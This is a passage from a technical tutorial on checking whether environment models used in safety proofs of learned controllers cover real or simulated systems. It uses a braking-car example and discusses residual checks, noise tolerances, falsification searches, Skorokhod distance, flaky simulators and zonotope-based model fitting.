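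A larger offset can look like a fault. Suppose the brakes work properly, so that the speeds are 4, 4, 4, 2, 0 and 0 m/s, but the speed signal reaches the log one step late. The log then reads 4, 4, 4, 4, 2 and 0, just as if the brakes had acted late. The error shows up in the distances. At the logged speed of 4 m/s at step 3, the car would move from 4 m to 2 m by step 4, but the logged distance at step 4 is 3 m. If the brakes had really acted late, the logged distances and speeds would agree. Checking equations that the tester trusts, such as the one linking speed to distance, can therefore help avoid wrongly blaming the model.

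### Checking a single step

If the log contains the full state without noise, the tester can check each step separately. For the braking car, the query for step k is to find a number w such that

dₖ₊₁ = dₖ − 0.5vₖ

vₖ₊₁ = max(0, vₖ − 0.5uₖ + w)

−0.1 ≤ w ≤ 0.1.

Everything except w is a logged constant. If the next speed is positive, w must equal vₖ₊₁ − vₖ + 0.5uₖ. If the next speed is zero, any permitted w up to 0.5uₖ − vₖ works.

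The table below applies the query to the car whose brakes act one step late. The residual is the logged next speed minus the speed the model predicts without disturbance.

| Step | d (m) | v (m/s) | Next v (m/s) | Commanded u (m/s²) | Residual with commanded u | Applied u (m/s²) | Residual with applied u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
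| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The query fails at step 2 when it uses the commanded action, because the residual is 2.0 m/s and the model allows at most 0.1 m/s. The residual is zero during coasting and steady braking, so a log that doesn't include the onset of braking would pass.

For a general linear model, x' = Ax + Bu + c + Ew, with the disturbance limited by Hw ≤ h, the tester first computes the residual

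rₖ = xₖ₊₁ − Axₖ − Buₖ − c

and then looks for a w with Ew = rₖ and Hw ≤ h. This is a linear program without an objective, and it has only as many unknowns as there are disturbances. If each state variable has its own independent disturbance, the program reduces to one interval check per variable. A piecewise-linear model needs at most one such program for each piece.

According to Rausch and Oehlerking, diagnosis software in industry typically compares residuals with a threshold. This usually, but not always, gives the same answer as the query. Suppose the car is moving at 0.4 m/s under full braking and the log shows 0.05 m/s one step later. The model predicts a standstill, so the residual is 0.05, which is below a threshold of 0.1. But w would have to be 1.65 to produce the logged speed, so the step lies outside T.

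An SMT solver can answer the query using the encoded formula from the safety proof, so the check also tests the encoding. Unlike in the safety proof, SAT is the good result, because it means that the model can produce the step. UNSAT means that the tester has found a violation of containment.

The distance equation has no disturbance, so it must hold exactly. A log that records 6 m as 5.99 m would fail, regardless of how well the brakes work. Lützow and colleagues point out the same problem in their pendulum model, where the angle update becomes infeasible if the modeler gives it no uncertainty of its own. The tester can allow for measurement error in the query, or the modeler can add a disturbance to the distance equation. Adding a disturbance changes T, so the solver has to repeat the safety proof.

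### Which action the log must contain

The last two columns of the table use the brake force that the car applied instead of the policy's command. The applied action at step 2 is 0, so the model correctly predicts 4 m/s and the comparison no longer reveals the fault. Every number in this log is accurate, but this comparison checks the model's response to the applied force, not to the command. The unrolled query connects the policy's output directly to the transition relation, so T has to cover everything between the command and the car's motion, including the delay.

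Hartung and colleagues checked the DLR car with both measured and requested inputs. Feeding the measured steering angle and acceleration into the model separates errors in the vehicle equations from errors in the actuators. But they note that this check may miss errors between the controller and the output, and they treat the check with requested inputs as the goal. In one test run, the requested and measured steering angles differed by more than 2°, and a simple delay model reduced the mismatch to about 0.5°. Their fitted actuator model for acceleration had a time constant of about a third of a second and delivered only 64% of a requested change.

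A tester can find out which action a log contains by feeding the logged observations back into the learned policy and comparing its output with the logged action. In the example, the policy returns 4 at a distance of 6 m, so a logged 0 shows that the recording point lies behind the brakes. The check requires the exact version of the policy that was running. The DLR team's controller was still under development during the test drives, and the team saved the matching version with each set of measurements.

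### When part of the state is hidden

If the log contains only some of the state variables, the tester cannot check a step alone, because the state in which it starts is unknown. A single query then has to find an initial state and a sequence of disturbances that reproduce the whole run. For a linear model with measured outputs y₀, …, yₙ, the unknowns are the states x₀, …, xₙ, the disturbances w₀, …, wₙ₋₁ and the measurement errors e₀, …, eₙ, subject to

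xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + c + Ewₖ and Hwₖ ≤ h for k = 0, …, n − 1

yₖ = Cxₖ + eₖ and |eₖ| ≤ ε for k = 0, …, n.

C selects or combines the state variables that the sensors measure, and ε is the largest error the tester allows. The query is still a linear program, although it grows with the length of the run. All steps must share the same initial state and disturbances. If each step had its own unknowns, as in the reachset programs of Lützow and colleagues, the query would test only reachset conformance.

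Control engineers call this problem model invalidation. In *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models*, Harirchi, Yong and Ozay (2017) formulate it for models that switch between several linear modes, when the log does not show which mode was active. They add a variable for each step and mode that is either 0 or 1. At each step, exactly one mode's variable is 1, and that mode's equations must hold, while slack variables disable the equations of the others. They prove that the resulting mixed-integer linear program is infeasible if and only if the model cannot have produced the data.

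In their formulation, the mode may switch freely. The braking model has one mode for a moving car and one for a stopped car. With free switching, the check would accept a run in which the car goes from 4 m/s to a standstill in one step. The tester therefore has to add the condition that the stopped mode applies only when v − 0.5u + w ≤ 0.

For nonlinear models, a solver may fail to find an explanation that exists. Hartung and colleagues divide the work so that solver errors cannot cause a false pass. An approximate search proposes an initial state and disturbances, and a separate simulation runs the model with them. The test passes only if all disturbances and measurement errors stay within their bounds. The search can therefore be fast and imprecise, as long as the final simulation is accurate. But a failed search does not prove that the model is wrong, so the tester should look at the run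 before changing anything.

### Choosing a tolerance for measurement noise

Noise makes the state uncertain even when every variable has a sensor. Suppose the braking car's speed sensor has an error of up to 0.05 m/s. One reading may be too low and the next too high, so a disturbance of 0.1 can produce a residual of 0.2. A check that allows only 0.1 would reject a correct model.

The error is more serious at high sampling rates. If a car logs its speed 100 times per second with the same sensor error, two successive readings can differ by 0.1 m/s at constant speed, which looks like an acceleration of 10 m/s². Hartung and colleagues found that a method that makes the model follow every reading exactly can greatly overestimate the disturbances, so they also used one that estimates disturbances and measurement errors together.

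Widening the limit for each step to 0.2 avoids the false alarms, but the check then misses faults that a query over the whole run would find. Suppose the brakes are 9% too weak, and the logged speeds over two steps of full braking are 4, 2.18 and 0.36 m/s. Both residuals are 0.18, so each step passes. But the first residual is possible only if the middle reading is too high, and the second only if it is too low. Over both steps together, the disturbances can contribute at most 0.2 and the errors in the first and last readings at most 0.1, for a total of 0.3. The residuals add up to 0.36, so no allowed run of the model matches the log.

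A tolerance that is too large hides bigger faults as well. For example, a log of the late-brake car might contain only the commanded actions and the distances 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 m. If the query fixes the start at 10 m and 4 m/s, the model can match this log only with a tolerance of at least 1.5 m, because the car stops at 1 m and the model never gets closer than 2.5 m. If the start is unknown, a tolerance of 0.525 m is enough, because the solver can assume that the car started at 10.525 m with a speed of 4.6 m/s and that every disturbance was 0.1. The tester should therefore include the initial condition I in the query whenever the run began there, but this constraint does not apply to a log that begins in the middle of a drive.

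These figures assume that the sensor made no errors. With an unlucky sequence of errors and an unknown start, a tolerance of 0.27 m is already enough to hide the late brakes.

Harirchi and colleagues show how to find such blind spots in advance. The tester writes the suspected fault as a second model and uses a solver to check whether both models can produce the same log of length T. If they cannot, a check over T steps will always detect the fault. If they can, the solver returns a distinguishability index between 0 and 1, which measures how much noise is needed to make the two logs identical. If the index levels off above zero as T increases, longer logs will probably not help, but a more precise sensor may. Their query leaves the inputs free, so for late brakes the solver could return a run in which the car coasts throughout, where the two models agree. The tester therefore has to fix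 an input sequence that includes the onset of braking.

Harirchi and Ozay (2016) prove in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* that if a fault must show within T steps, the tester can check a moving window of T steps instead of an entire long recording and still be guaranteed to detect that fault. Other faults may need longer windows.

The tester should base the tolerance on evidence about the sensor, not on the size of the mismatch they hope to explain. The DLR team compared its satellite positioning with a surveying instrument that tracked the car from the ground, but the instrument worked only below 6 m/s, and the team's later conformance runs were at 10 m/s. In later work with the same car, Rausch and Oehlerking allowed an error of 0.5° in its heading. For some maneuvers, this was about as large as the whole deviation between the measurements and the undisturbed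 model. Those runs passed, but they could not reveal an error in the predicted heading smaller than about half a degree.

### Measured values and true values

A pass means that the model can produce the logged values, not that the car's true states formed a run of the model. With a tolerance of 1.5 m, the late-brake car passes the distance check even though it crosses the two-meter line and the matching run of the model does not. Lützow and colleagues accordingly state that, when measurements are noisy, their guarantees apply to the measured quantities, not the true ones.

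The policy also reads the measured values, so they are the right ones to use for it. The unrolled query then has to include the measurement error between the state and the policy's input, up to the same bound used in the conformance check. The safety property usually concerns the true values, so it needs an extra margin. If the distance sensor is accurate to 0.05 m, a proof that the measured distance never falls below 2.05 m implies that the true distance never falls below 2 m.

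Filtering the measurements also changes what a conformance result means. Lützow and colleagues smoothed the measurements from their industrial robot, and they note that its conformance relations and guarantees refer to the filtered signals. A filter can remove sensor noise but also a short jerk that the real arm made, so the tester should check raw signals if the policy reads them.

### Simulators and deployed systems

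A simulator avoids many of these problems. The tester can read every variable without noise and start the simulator in any state. Single-step queries are then enough, and they can run in parallel. In the wind turbine case, Hartung and colleagues checked 78,304 states from the FAST simulator this way, at average wind speeds of 8, 10 and 12 m/s.

The team set no limit on the disturbances in advance and computed the size that each step required. Almost any log passes when every equation allows unlimited disturbances, so the informative result is how large they had to be. For the rotor speed, most of the required disturbances were smaller than the fastest change in the reference data. For the tower's motion, many were larger, because the model did not capture how the tower bends. The team concluded that the model was a good starting point for development, which is a much weaker claim than conformance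 within bounds tight enough for a proof.

Resetting a simulator can hide a fault when the simulator contains state that the model omits. To test the onset of braking, a tester might set the simulator to 6 m and 4 m/s and command u = 4. The outcome depends on the earlier command still queued in the simulated brakes. If the reset replaces it with the new command, the brakes respond at once and the fault does not appear. It is safer to restore a snapshot of all the simulator's variables, including internal ones, from an actual run.

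A simulator can also respond differently once a controller is in the loop. The research center Tecnalia compared a simple car model with a detailed simulation of a Renault Twizy. The disturbances needed to make the model match the simulator were close to zero when the steering commands depended only on the planned path, but not when feedback was switched on. Runs with fixed inputs may therefore understate the disturbance that a model must include when a policy is in control.

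A tester checking a deployed system has only its logs. The tester cannot choose to start a car at 6 m and 4 m/s, and the car may have no sensor for the pressure in its brake lines. For the DLR car, Hartung and colleagues had 40 runs, five of each of eight maneuvers. One set of bounds covered all 40 runs with the measured inputs, and another covered them with the requested inputs. With the requested inputs and the actuator model, the bound on the longitudinal disturbance fell from 0.1 to 0.02 times the acceleration of gravity. But much of the uncertainty had moved to other parts of the model, since the team also had to allow errors of 0.5 m/s² and 1° in the commands and raised the tolerance for the measured speed from 0.05 to 0.2 m/s.

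The car's model passed every test but could not be used for a proof, because in first trials its reachable sets kept growing instead of settling around the planned path. Hartung and colleagues suspected that the worst combination of sensor and actuator errors might destabilize even the real car.

Bosch wanted a mobile robot to move among pedestrians without stopping whenever someone came near. Its model limited pedestrians to a speed of 2 m/s and an acceleration of 0.6 m/s². The team tested the model for reachset conformance against a video of a street in Zurich, using 20,084 test cases of 1.6 seconds each from 420 pedestrians. Of these, 19,843 (98.8%) passed. In 229 of the failed cases the person moved too fast, and in the other 12 the person changed direction too quickly.

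The team described these people as outside its assumptions, concluded that the model conforms to pedestrians who only walk, and suggested using it where people can be restricted to walking, such as in a production plant. That condition is legitimate if the plant enforces it. On the street in the video, the 241 failures violate containment, and a proof based on this model would not cover them. The acceleration limit came from the same video, so the passed cases are weaker evidence for it than new recordings would be.

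## Searching for the run that departs most from the model

Randomly chosen runs are weak evidence for a model, because the steps that would expose a fault may be rare. Suppose a car begins to brake once in every 1,000 logged steps. A tester who checks 300 randomly drawn steps has a probability of 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.74, of never seeing the car begin to brake. The car with late brakes departs from the model only when braking begins, so it would usually pass. Even a sample of 3,000 steps would miss the fault about one time in twenty.

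A tester who already suspects the onset can pick those steps out of the log. To find faults nobody has thought of, an algorithm can choose each test case based on earlier results. Engineers call this search falsification because the goal is to refute a claim, in this case that the model covers the target system.

### A measure the search can maximize

The search algorithm needs a number that shows how close each run came to failing, because a pass-or-fail check gives it no direction while every run passes. For the braking car, the tester can find the smallest disturbance |w| that explains each step, divide it by the permitted 0.1, and use the largest result in the run as its score. Any score above 1 is a violation, and the late brakes give a score of 20. Runs that score 0.2 and 0.9 both pass, but variations of the run at 0.9 are the better place to look for a failure. For other models, the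 score is the factor by which the uncertainty set must grow before the model can produce the run.

Rausch and Oehlerking use a similar score for reachset conformance. For each face of the reachable set, they divide the measured output's distance from the face by the distance from the set's center to that face. The run's score, which the search has to minimize, is the smallest ratio over all faces and time steps. It is 1 if every output lies at the center of its set, 0 if an output lies on a boundary, and negative if one lies outside. At step 3, the late-brake car is moving at 4 m/s where the model allows 1.7 to 2.3 m/s, so its score is (2.3 − 4)/0.3, or about −5.7.

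A mismatch with the model is often easier to find than a collision, which the tester could also search for directly in the target system without using the model. Suppose the brakes are 20% too weak. Without disturbances, the car stops at 2.4 m, outside the forbidden zone, but the residual in its first braking step is already 0.4 m/s, four times the limit. The car stops inside the zone, at 1.9 m, only if a disturbance of 0.1 also pushes it forward at every step. A search for collisions would have to find such disturbances as well as the fault, whereas the conformance test needs only one ordinary run. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, add that much of a complex system's behavior appears in no written specification, so comparing the system with its model can expose faults that no listed property covers.

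### Comparing outputs that differ in timing

Many models used in industry are deterministic, so they have no uncertainty set to scale. For each test case, the tester has two curves, one from each system, and needs a way to measure the distance between them. The obvious measure, the largest difference at any single moment, works badly for signals that jump.

Suppose the deceleration jumps from 0 to 4 m/s² at 1.00 s in a model and at 1.05 s in a simulator, and both logs have a sample every 0.01 s. The largest pointwise error is 4 m/s², the same as if the simulator's brakes had never responded, even though the curves differ for only 0.05 s.

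Abbas and colleagues therefore use a relation with two tolerances, τ for time and ε for values. Two sampled outputs y and y′ are (τ, ε)-close if

- for every sample yᵢ at time tᵢ there is a sample y′ₖ at a time t′ₖ with |tᵢ − t′ₖ| < τ and ‖yᵢ − y′ₖ‖ < ε, and
- the same holds with y and y′ exchanged.

The full definition also requires matching samples to come after the same number of mode switches, if the tester can observe the modes. In the example, the model's last zero is at 0.99 s and the simulator's is at 1.04 s, a gap of 0.05 s. The model's first 4 also comes 0.05 s before the simulator's. Both gaps are smaller than τ = 0.06 s, so the two outputs are close for every positive ε.

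The time tolerance can also hide a serious fault. Without disturbances, the model's speeds are 4, 4, 4, 2, 0 and 0 m/s, and the late-brake car's are 4, 4, 4, 4, 2 and 0 m/s. The car's speeds lag the model's by one step of 0.5 s, so with τ = 0.6 s they count as close for every positive ε. Yet the model stops at 3 m and the late-brake car at 1 m. If the tester compares distances instead, ε has to exceed 2 m for the two runs to count as close. It is therefore important to compare the quantity used in the property and to keep τ well below any delay that would matter.

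Closeness also does not account for the order of events. Suppose the simulator's brakes engage on time at 1.00 s, drop out at 1.02 s and engage again at 1.03 s. The zeros during the dropout are within 0.06 s of zeros that the model produced before braking began, so the outputs are again close for every positive ε.

The Skorokhod metric prevents such matches by letting time stretch and shrink but never run backward. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, use it for conformance testing. A retiming r is a continuous, strictly increasing function that maps the time axis of one trace onto that of the other. The distance between traces x and y is the smallest value, over all retimings, of

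max( sup |r(t) − t|, sup ‖x(r(t)) − y(t)‖ ).

The first term is the largest shift in time, and the second is the largest difference in value after the shift. If one second counts as much as 1 m/s², the late jump has a distance of about 0.05 and the dropout has a distance of at least 2. A retimed version of the model's output can only rise, so it cannot be near 4 before the dropout and near 0 during it, and must be off by at least 2 at one of the two points.

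Rausch and Oehlerking show that the relations are nested if τ is larger than ε. Every trace that is pointwise within ε of a reference is also within a Skorokhod distance of ε from it, and every trace within that Skorokhod distance is also (τ, ε)-close to it.

There are infinitely many retimings, but *Computing the Skorokhod Distance between Polygonal Traces* (Majumdar and Prabhu, 2014) gives an algorithm that computes the distance in polynomial time when straight lines connect the samples. Deshmukh and colleagues made it faster by matching each segment only to segments within a window. A narrow window can overstate the distance. In tests with two water tanks, where one version of the system had a delayed valve, widening the window from 20 to 100 segments lowered the average distance from 8.58 to 7.72 and raised the computing time from 0.8 to 3.8 seconds. A tester who finds a large distance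 should therefore recompute it with a wider window before attributing it to an error in the model.

Because one number covers both time and value, the tester has to decide how much delay is equivalent to a given error in value. For an aircraft pitch controller, Deshmukh and colleagues set a distance of 1 equal to 0.5 s or 0.08 radians, the largest deviations they would tolerate. They compared a continuous controller with digital versions that updated at fixed intervals. The largest distance they found was 0.012 for updates every 0.01 s and 1.51 for updates every 0.5 s.

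### The falsification loop

Abbas and colleagues turn conformance testing into an optimization problem that existing tools can handle. Their method has five steps:

1. Describe each input signal by a finite number of parameters, such as throttle positions at a few moments, and choose an initial state and parameter values.
2. Run the model and the target system on this test case. The method needs only their outputs, so both can be black boxes.
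3. Express (τ, ε)-closeness as a formula in temporal logic, which states that at every sample, at least one time-shifted copy of the other output lies within ε.
4. Compute the formula's robustness, a number that is positive if the outputs are close and negative if they are not.
5. Let an optimizer choose the next test case so as to lower the robustness, and stop when it becomes negative or the test budget runs out.

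For a pair of outputs, let ε(τ) be the smallest value tolerance at which the two conform for a given τ. To find it, the tester measures the distance from each sample in either output to its closest match in the other within the time window, then takes the largest of these distances. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the minimum and maximum.) The robustness is ε − ε(τ), so the optimizer searches for the test case with the largest ε(τ).

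The robustness can have many local minima, where every small change to the test raises it even though a very different test would give a lower value. Abbas and colleagues therefore use simulated annealing, a global search method that sometimes accepts a test with higher robustness to escape a local minimum. They run the search with their tool S-TaLiRo.

Often the tester doesn't know in advance which tolerance to test. Outputs that are close for one pair of tolerances are also close for any larger pair, so for a fixed τ there is a single threshold between the values of ε that fail and those that pass. A binary search can find this threshold by running the falsifier with the middle value in each round and discarding half of the remaining range.

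If the falsifier finds a counterexample during this binary search, ε is certainly too small, but if it finds none, the optimizer may have missed one. The final ε may therefore underestimate the worst mismatch, but it can't overestimate it by more than the width of the last interval.

Abbas and colleagues tried the method on three systems. One was a fuel controller whose detailed version used look-up tables where the model had polynomials. For τ = 0.01 s and runs of 85 s, the threshold for ε was about 0.718. The outputs separated and met again, so comparing them only at the end of each run would have missed most of the difference.

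Another experiment compared a simple automatic transmission model, built from 69 blocks, with a commercial engine model that had 56 state variables and many components whose code was hidden. After 31 rounds, binary search found a threshold of about 4.88 for τ = 0.0005 s. This threshold combines engine speed and vehicle speed, so a tester can't use it as a margin on either without first scaling the two outputs sensibly.

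The experiment on a navigation benchmark with 16 modes shows more about how reliable the search is. Abbas and colleagues made 15 altered versions and required each to return to the model's mode within 0.5 s whenever the modes differed. They ran 20 searches of up to 500 tests on every version. When they shifted the vertical boundaries between modes, every search found a failure in its first test. But for two versions with small changes to the dynamics, only 17 and 13 of the 20 searches found a failure. A tester who ran a single search would have had about one chance in three of passing the second of these versions, even though it was known to violate the requirement.

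No search found a failure in the three versions with shifted horizontal boundaries. Abbas and colleagues conclude that such shifts cannot affect conformance, but 10,000 passed tests per version do not prove this.

Deshmukh and colleagues use the same loop to maximize the Skorokhod distance, with a local optimizer called Nelder-Mead. In one case, two engine models differed only in the numerical method the controller used to compute an integral. After 296 simulations and about 11 minutes, the search found an input with a distance of 1.04, just above the permitted 1.0. When someone encodes a simulator's equations by hand, the choice of integration method alone can therefore exceed the tolerance.

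### Searches that build a picture of the mismatch

If each test is expensive, it pays to think longer about which one to run next. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores measured so far. For every untested set of parameters, the fit predicts a score and an uncertainty, which grows with the distance from earlier tests. Rausch and Oehlerking use it in a loop:

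1. Run some initial tests, for example at the extremes of the permitted parameters.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to all scores.
3. Pick the test that looks most useful, either because its predicted score is bad or because the prediction is very uncertain.
4. Run this test, add its score to the data, and return to step 2.

Rausch and Oehlerking tried the loop on a vehicle model with six state variables, using a detailed simulation with 26 state variables as the target system. Both followed planned paths with the same tracking controller. The search varied the speed, width and duration of three maneuvers, and for double lane changes also the time spent in the other lane. The model's uncertainty had been fitted to the 32 combinations of extreme values of these parameters, so the model conformed in those cases by construction. They then ran 500 random tests and 500 Bayesian tests for each maneuver.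 The table gives the lowest scores, in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Maneuver | Extreme values | Bayesian search | Random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane change | 7.02 | 7.09 | 7.78 |
| Double lane change | 5.30 | 5.38 | 6.28 |
| Swerve | 2.74 | 3.29 | 3.78 |

The Bayesian search found harder tests than random sampling, but neither found a violation or a score below those at the extremes. Rausch and Oehlerking conjecture that fitting the model at the extremes may be enough for some systems. This is plausible for smooth vehicle dynamics, but there is no reason to expect it of a target system with switches, delays or software faults. The hardest extreme is also not always the obvious one. For the single lane change, it was the slowest maneuver, which lasted 12 s, rather than the 4 s version.

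The fitted process can also estimate the probability that another random test will fail, but the estimate depends heavily on how smooth the scores are assumed to be. For the same 500 swerve tests, Rausch and Oehlerking obtained estimates of 50%, 1% and 0% by changing one setting.

Newer methods replace the target system with a fast imitation during most of the search. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) trains a neural network or a decision tree on recorded runs, then searches it for violations. The decision tree is meant to reduce the considerable computing power needed to train and search the network. *SimFusion* (2026) tests driving systems with simulations of different fidelity, and *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a language model to search. All three were designed to test systems rather than environment models, but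 a tester can adapt them by searching for runs with a high mismatch score. Any failure found in an imitation has to be replayed on the target system, because an error in the imitation may have caused it.

### From closeness to a safety proof

A simulator can stay within a millimeter of the model in every run and still never produce a run that the model allows. An UNSAT result for the model then does not carry over to the simulator. To use a closeness result, the tester can either prove the property with a margin or enlarge the model's outputs by the tolerance.

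Khakpour and Mousavi point out that the formal setting of (τ, ε)-closeness does not allow nondeterminism, because each test case has exactly one output. The natural reference for the braking car is therefore the model with w = 0, in which the distances are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 3 m and the car stops at 3 m. *Computing Distances between Reach Flowpipes* (2016) instead treats distances between whole sets of traces.

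Suppose the tester runs the policy in both the model and the simulator and finds that their distances are close with ε = 0.4 m. If the solver proves d ≥ 2.4 for the model and the tolerance holds for all runs, the simulated car never comes closer than 2 m. The proof succeeds with 0.6 m to spare. The time tolerance doesn't affect the 2 m bound, because every distance in the simulator is within 0.4 m of some distance in the model, and every distance in the model is at least 2.4 m.

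To enlarge the outputs instead, the modeler adds an error e with |e| ≤ 0.4 to the distance at each step and uses d + e in both the policy's input and the property. At step 2 the policy receives a value between 5.6 and 6.4 m and brakes as before. The smallest value of d + e is 2.6 m, so the query for 2 m is UNSAT. The enlarged model contains every distance trace that stays within 0.4 m of the original at each step, so trace conformance holds again.

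With ε = 0.8 m, the two methods give different answers. The margin still looks sufficient, because the model's closest distance of 3 m exceeds 2.8 m. But in the enlarged model, the reported distance may be 6.8 m when the car is at 6 m. The policy then coasts for one more step, and the car stops at 1 m, as the car with late brakes did.

The margin is enough if the tester measured closeness with the policy running in both loops. If both systems received the same fixed inputs instead, only the enlarged model is safe, because a small error in what the policy reads can change what it does. In that case, the query must also include a time tolerance. With τ = 0.6 s, the policy might read the previous step's distance of 8 m when the car is at 6 m, and again brake one step late.

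Properties with deadlines need a margin in time as well. In Rausch and Oehlerking's example, a model's velocity stays above 10 between times 1 and 3, which proves only that the velocity of a (τ, ε)-close system stays above 10 − ε between 1 + τ and 3 − τ. Deshmukh and colleagues prove for the Skorokhod metric that if two traces are less than δ apart and one satisfies a timed formula, the other satisfies the same formula with looser limits. A limit on the time between two events loosens by 2δ, because one event may come earlier and the other later. Suppose δ = 0.1, with one second counting as much as 1 m/s, and the car must slow to below 1 m/s within two seconds of the brakes engaging. The solver then has to prove that the model slows to below 0.9 m/s within 1.8 seconds.

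The margin should also allow for the possibility that the search missed the largest mismatch, and for behavior between samples, which a sampled log omits. To account for sampling, Deshmukh and colleagues add twice the largest error that it can cause in one trace.

Rausch and Oehlerking are skeptical of using distances for verification because they find the resulting guarantees very conservative or absent. They prefer to build the permitted deviation into the model as a disturbance and test for containment, as the braking model does with w. Their approach seems right when the modeler can change the model. Distances are still useful for steering a search and for comparing two deterministic programs that nobody intends to rewrite.

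### Where to aim

The policy being verified should normally choose the actions during the search, because the proof relies on the model only in the states that policy reaches. The optimizer then varies everything except the actions. For the braking car, the initial distance and speed are fixed, so the optimizer varies only what the model leaves out or treats as a disturbance, such as the slope of the road, the temperature of the brakes and the command still waiting in the brake system.

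Some mismatches threaten the proof more than others. In the model's worst run, the car stops at 2.5 m, leaving 0.5 m of slack. An extra 0.25 m/s of speed error in the first coasting step uses up that slack, because the car carries the extra speed through four steps. In the last braking step before the car stops, using up the slack takes an error of 1 m/s. The tester can weight each residual by how much slack it uses up, to direct the search toward the most damaging errors.

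In larger models, the solver can find the critical states. The tester raises the required distance until the answer changes from UNSAT to SAT. For the braking car, this happens just above 2.5 m. The solver's counterexample is then close to the worst run, and its states are good starting points for simulator tests.

Boundaries between modes deserve extra tests because a small difference there can send the two systems in different directions, as the vertical boundaries in the navigation benchmark did. For the braking car, the obvious places to test are the change of command from 0 to 4 and the moment when the car stops. In *A Tool Prototype for Model-Based Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by contrast, Aerts, Mousavi and Reniers generate only test cases that stay at least τ and ε away from every boundary, because a permitted deviation near a boundary could put the implementation in another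 mode, where the planned inputs no longer apply. This restriction is sensible for judging an implementation against a tolerance, but a safety proof needs the model to allow whatever the target system does near the boundary, so a failure there counts like any other.

Finally, part of the budget should go to regions that the search would not choose by score alone. With late brakes, for example, the score gives an optimizer no guidance until a run includes a brake onset. Rausch and Oehlerking suggest combining optimization with coverage of the states that the model can reach. They warn that covering the inputs evenly does not replace this, because very different inputs can lead to nearly the same states. They describe a method by the computer scientist Thao Dang that repeatedly picks a poorly covered region and grows a tree of test runs toward it.

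### Simulators that do not repeat themselves

Many simulators can give different results for the same test, which violates an assumption of the search. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Osikowicz and colleagues of CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. A third of the driving scenarios they ran were potentially flaky, meaning that the outcome could change between identical runs. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found a much lower rate, with 1% to 5% of tests flaky, depending on what counted as a failure.

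*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names physics calculations, image rendering and parallel execution as causes of flakiness. Unrecorded inputs may also contribute. For example, *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA does not log how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it placed in the scene.

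The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests, which is reasonable when building a data set but wrong for testing containment. If the simulator is the target system, the model must allow everything it does, so even one failure in ten identical runs is a violation. A search should therefore repeat its most promising tests and keep the worst score, not the average. It should also save the random seed and, if possible, the simulator's complete state, so someone can reproduce the failure.

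Repeating tests takes a lot of time. If a test exposes a fault in one run out of ten, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. The CARLA scenarios in the 2025 study on hidden variables took about 13 minutes each, so 29 runs of a single test case would take more than six hours.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in several simulators and trusting results more when they match. This helps developers tell whether a driving system has a real defect. For conformance, a failure in only one simulator still counts if the proof is supposed to cover that simulator. But if the difference comes from a simulator bug that the physical car doesn't share, the tester should fix the simulator, because widening the model to include the bug would only make the safety property harder to prove.

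## Enlarging or restructuring a model that fails the test

Once the tester has ruled out logging errors and simulator bugs, a failed test means that the target system can do something the transition relation excludes. The modeler can enlarge the uncertainty set until it covers the failed run, which software can do automatically, or change the equations so that they predict the run. Changing the equations takes someone who understands why the run failed, but for the car with late brakes it is the only repair that leads to a useful proof.

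### Keeping the equations and fitting the uncertainty

Conformant identification enlarges a model automatically. It starts from a nominal model, which predicts a single next state, adds disturbances to its equations, and computes the smallest uncertainty set under which the model allows every recorded run. For the braking car, the nominal model has w = 0. If the largest residual in all the logs were 0.07 m/s, the smallest set would be |w| ≤ 0.07, and the modeler's bound of 0.1 would have been slightly larger than needed.

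*Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) traces the idea of enlarging a model's uncertainty to work by Althoff and Dolan in 2012, which increased the uncertainty in small steps until it covered all measurements. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) replaced this trial and error with a linear program for robots with linear models. Later work extended the program to nonlinear models and to the stricter conformance relations.

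The result holds for the recorded runs. Althoff (2023), in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*, points out that nobody can verify conformance for a real system, only check it on samples. The next section covers the statistical question of how likely the fitted model is to allow the next run.

### Zonotopes

These methods describe uncertainty sets as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a center c and a list of vectors called generators, and it contains every point

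c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ, with each λᵢ between −1 and 1.

The interval |w| ≤ 0.1 is a zonotope with center 0 and the single generator 0.1. In two dimensions, two generators give a parallelogram and three usually give a hexagon.

Generators can link variables. A steady push that adds 0.1 m/s to the car's speed over half a second also brings it 0.025 m closer to the obstacle than it would otherwise be. The generator (−0.025, 0.1) for distance and speed makes the two change together, while two separate intervals would also allow the speed to change without the distance.

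Zonotopes suit this work because linear models turn them into other zonotopes. Multiplying a zonotope by a matrix only requires multiplying its center and generators by that matrix. Adding two zonotopes only requires adding their centers and joining their lists of generators. The reachable sets of a linear model therefore remain easy to compute over many steps.

The modeler chooses the directions of the generators in advance, as the columns of a matrix G called the template. The program finds only their lengths, by choosing a scaling factor αⱼ ≥ 0 for each column. If αⱼ is zero, the model can reproduce the recorded runs without that kind of disturbance.

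### From containment to a linear program

Take a linear model with a known initial state and a recorded output sequence. Let Δₖ be the measured output at step k minus the output that the nominal model predicts. In a linear model the effects of the disturbances add up, so the model can produce the run if there are disturbances w₀, w₁ and so on in the uncertainty set with

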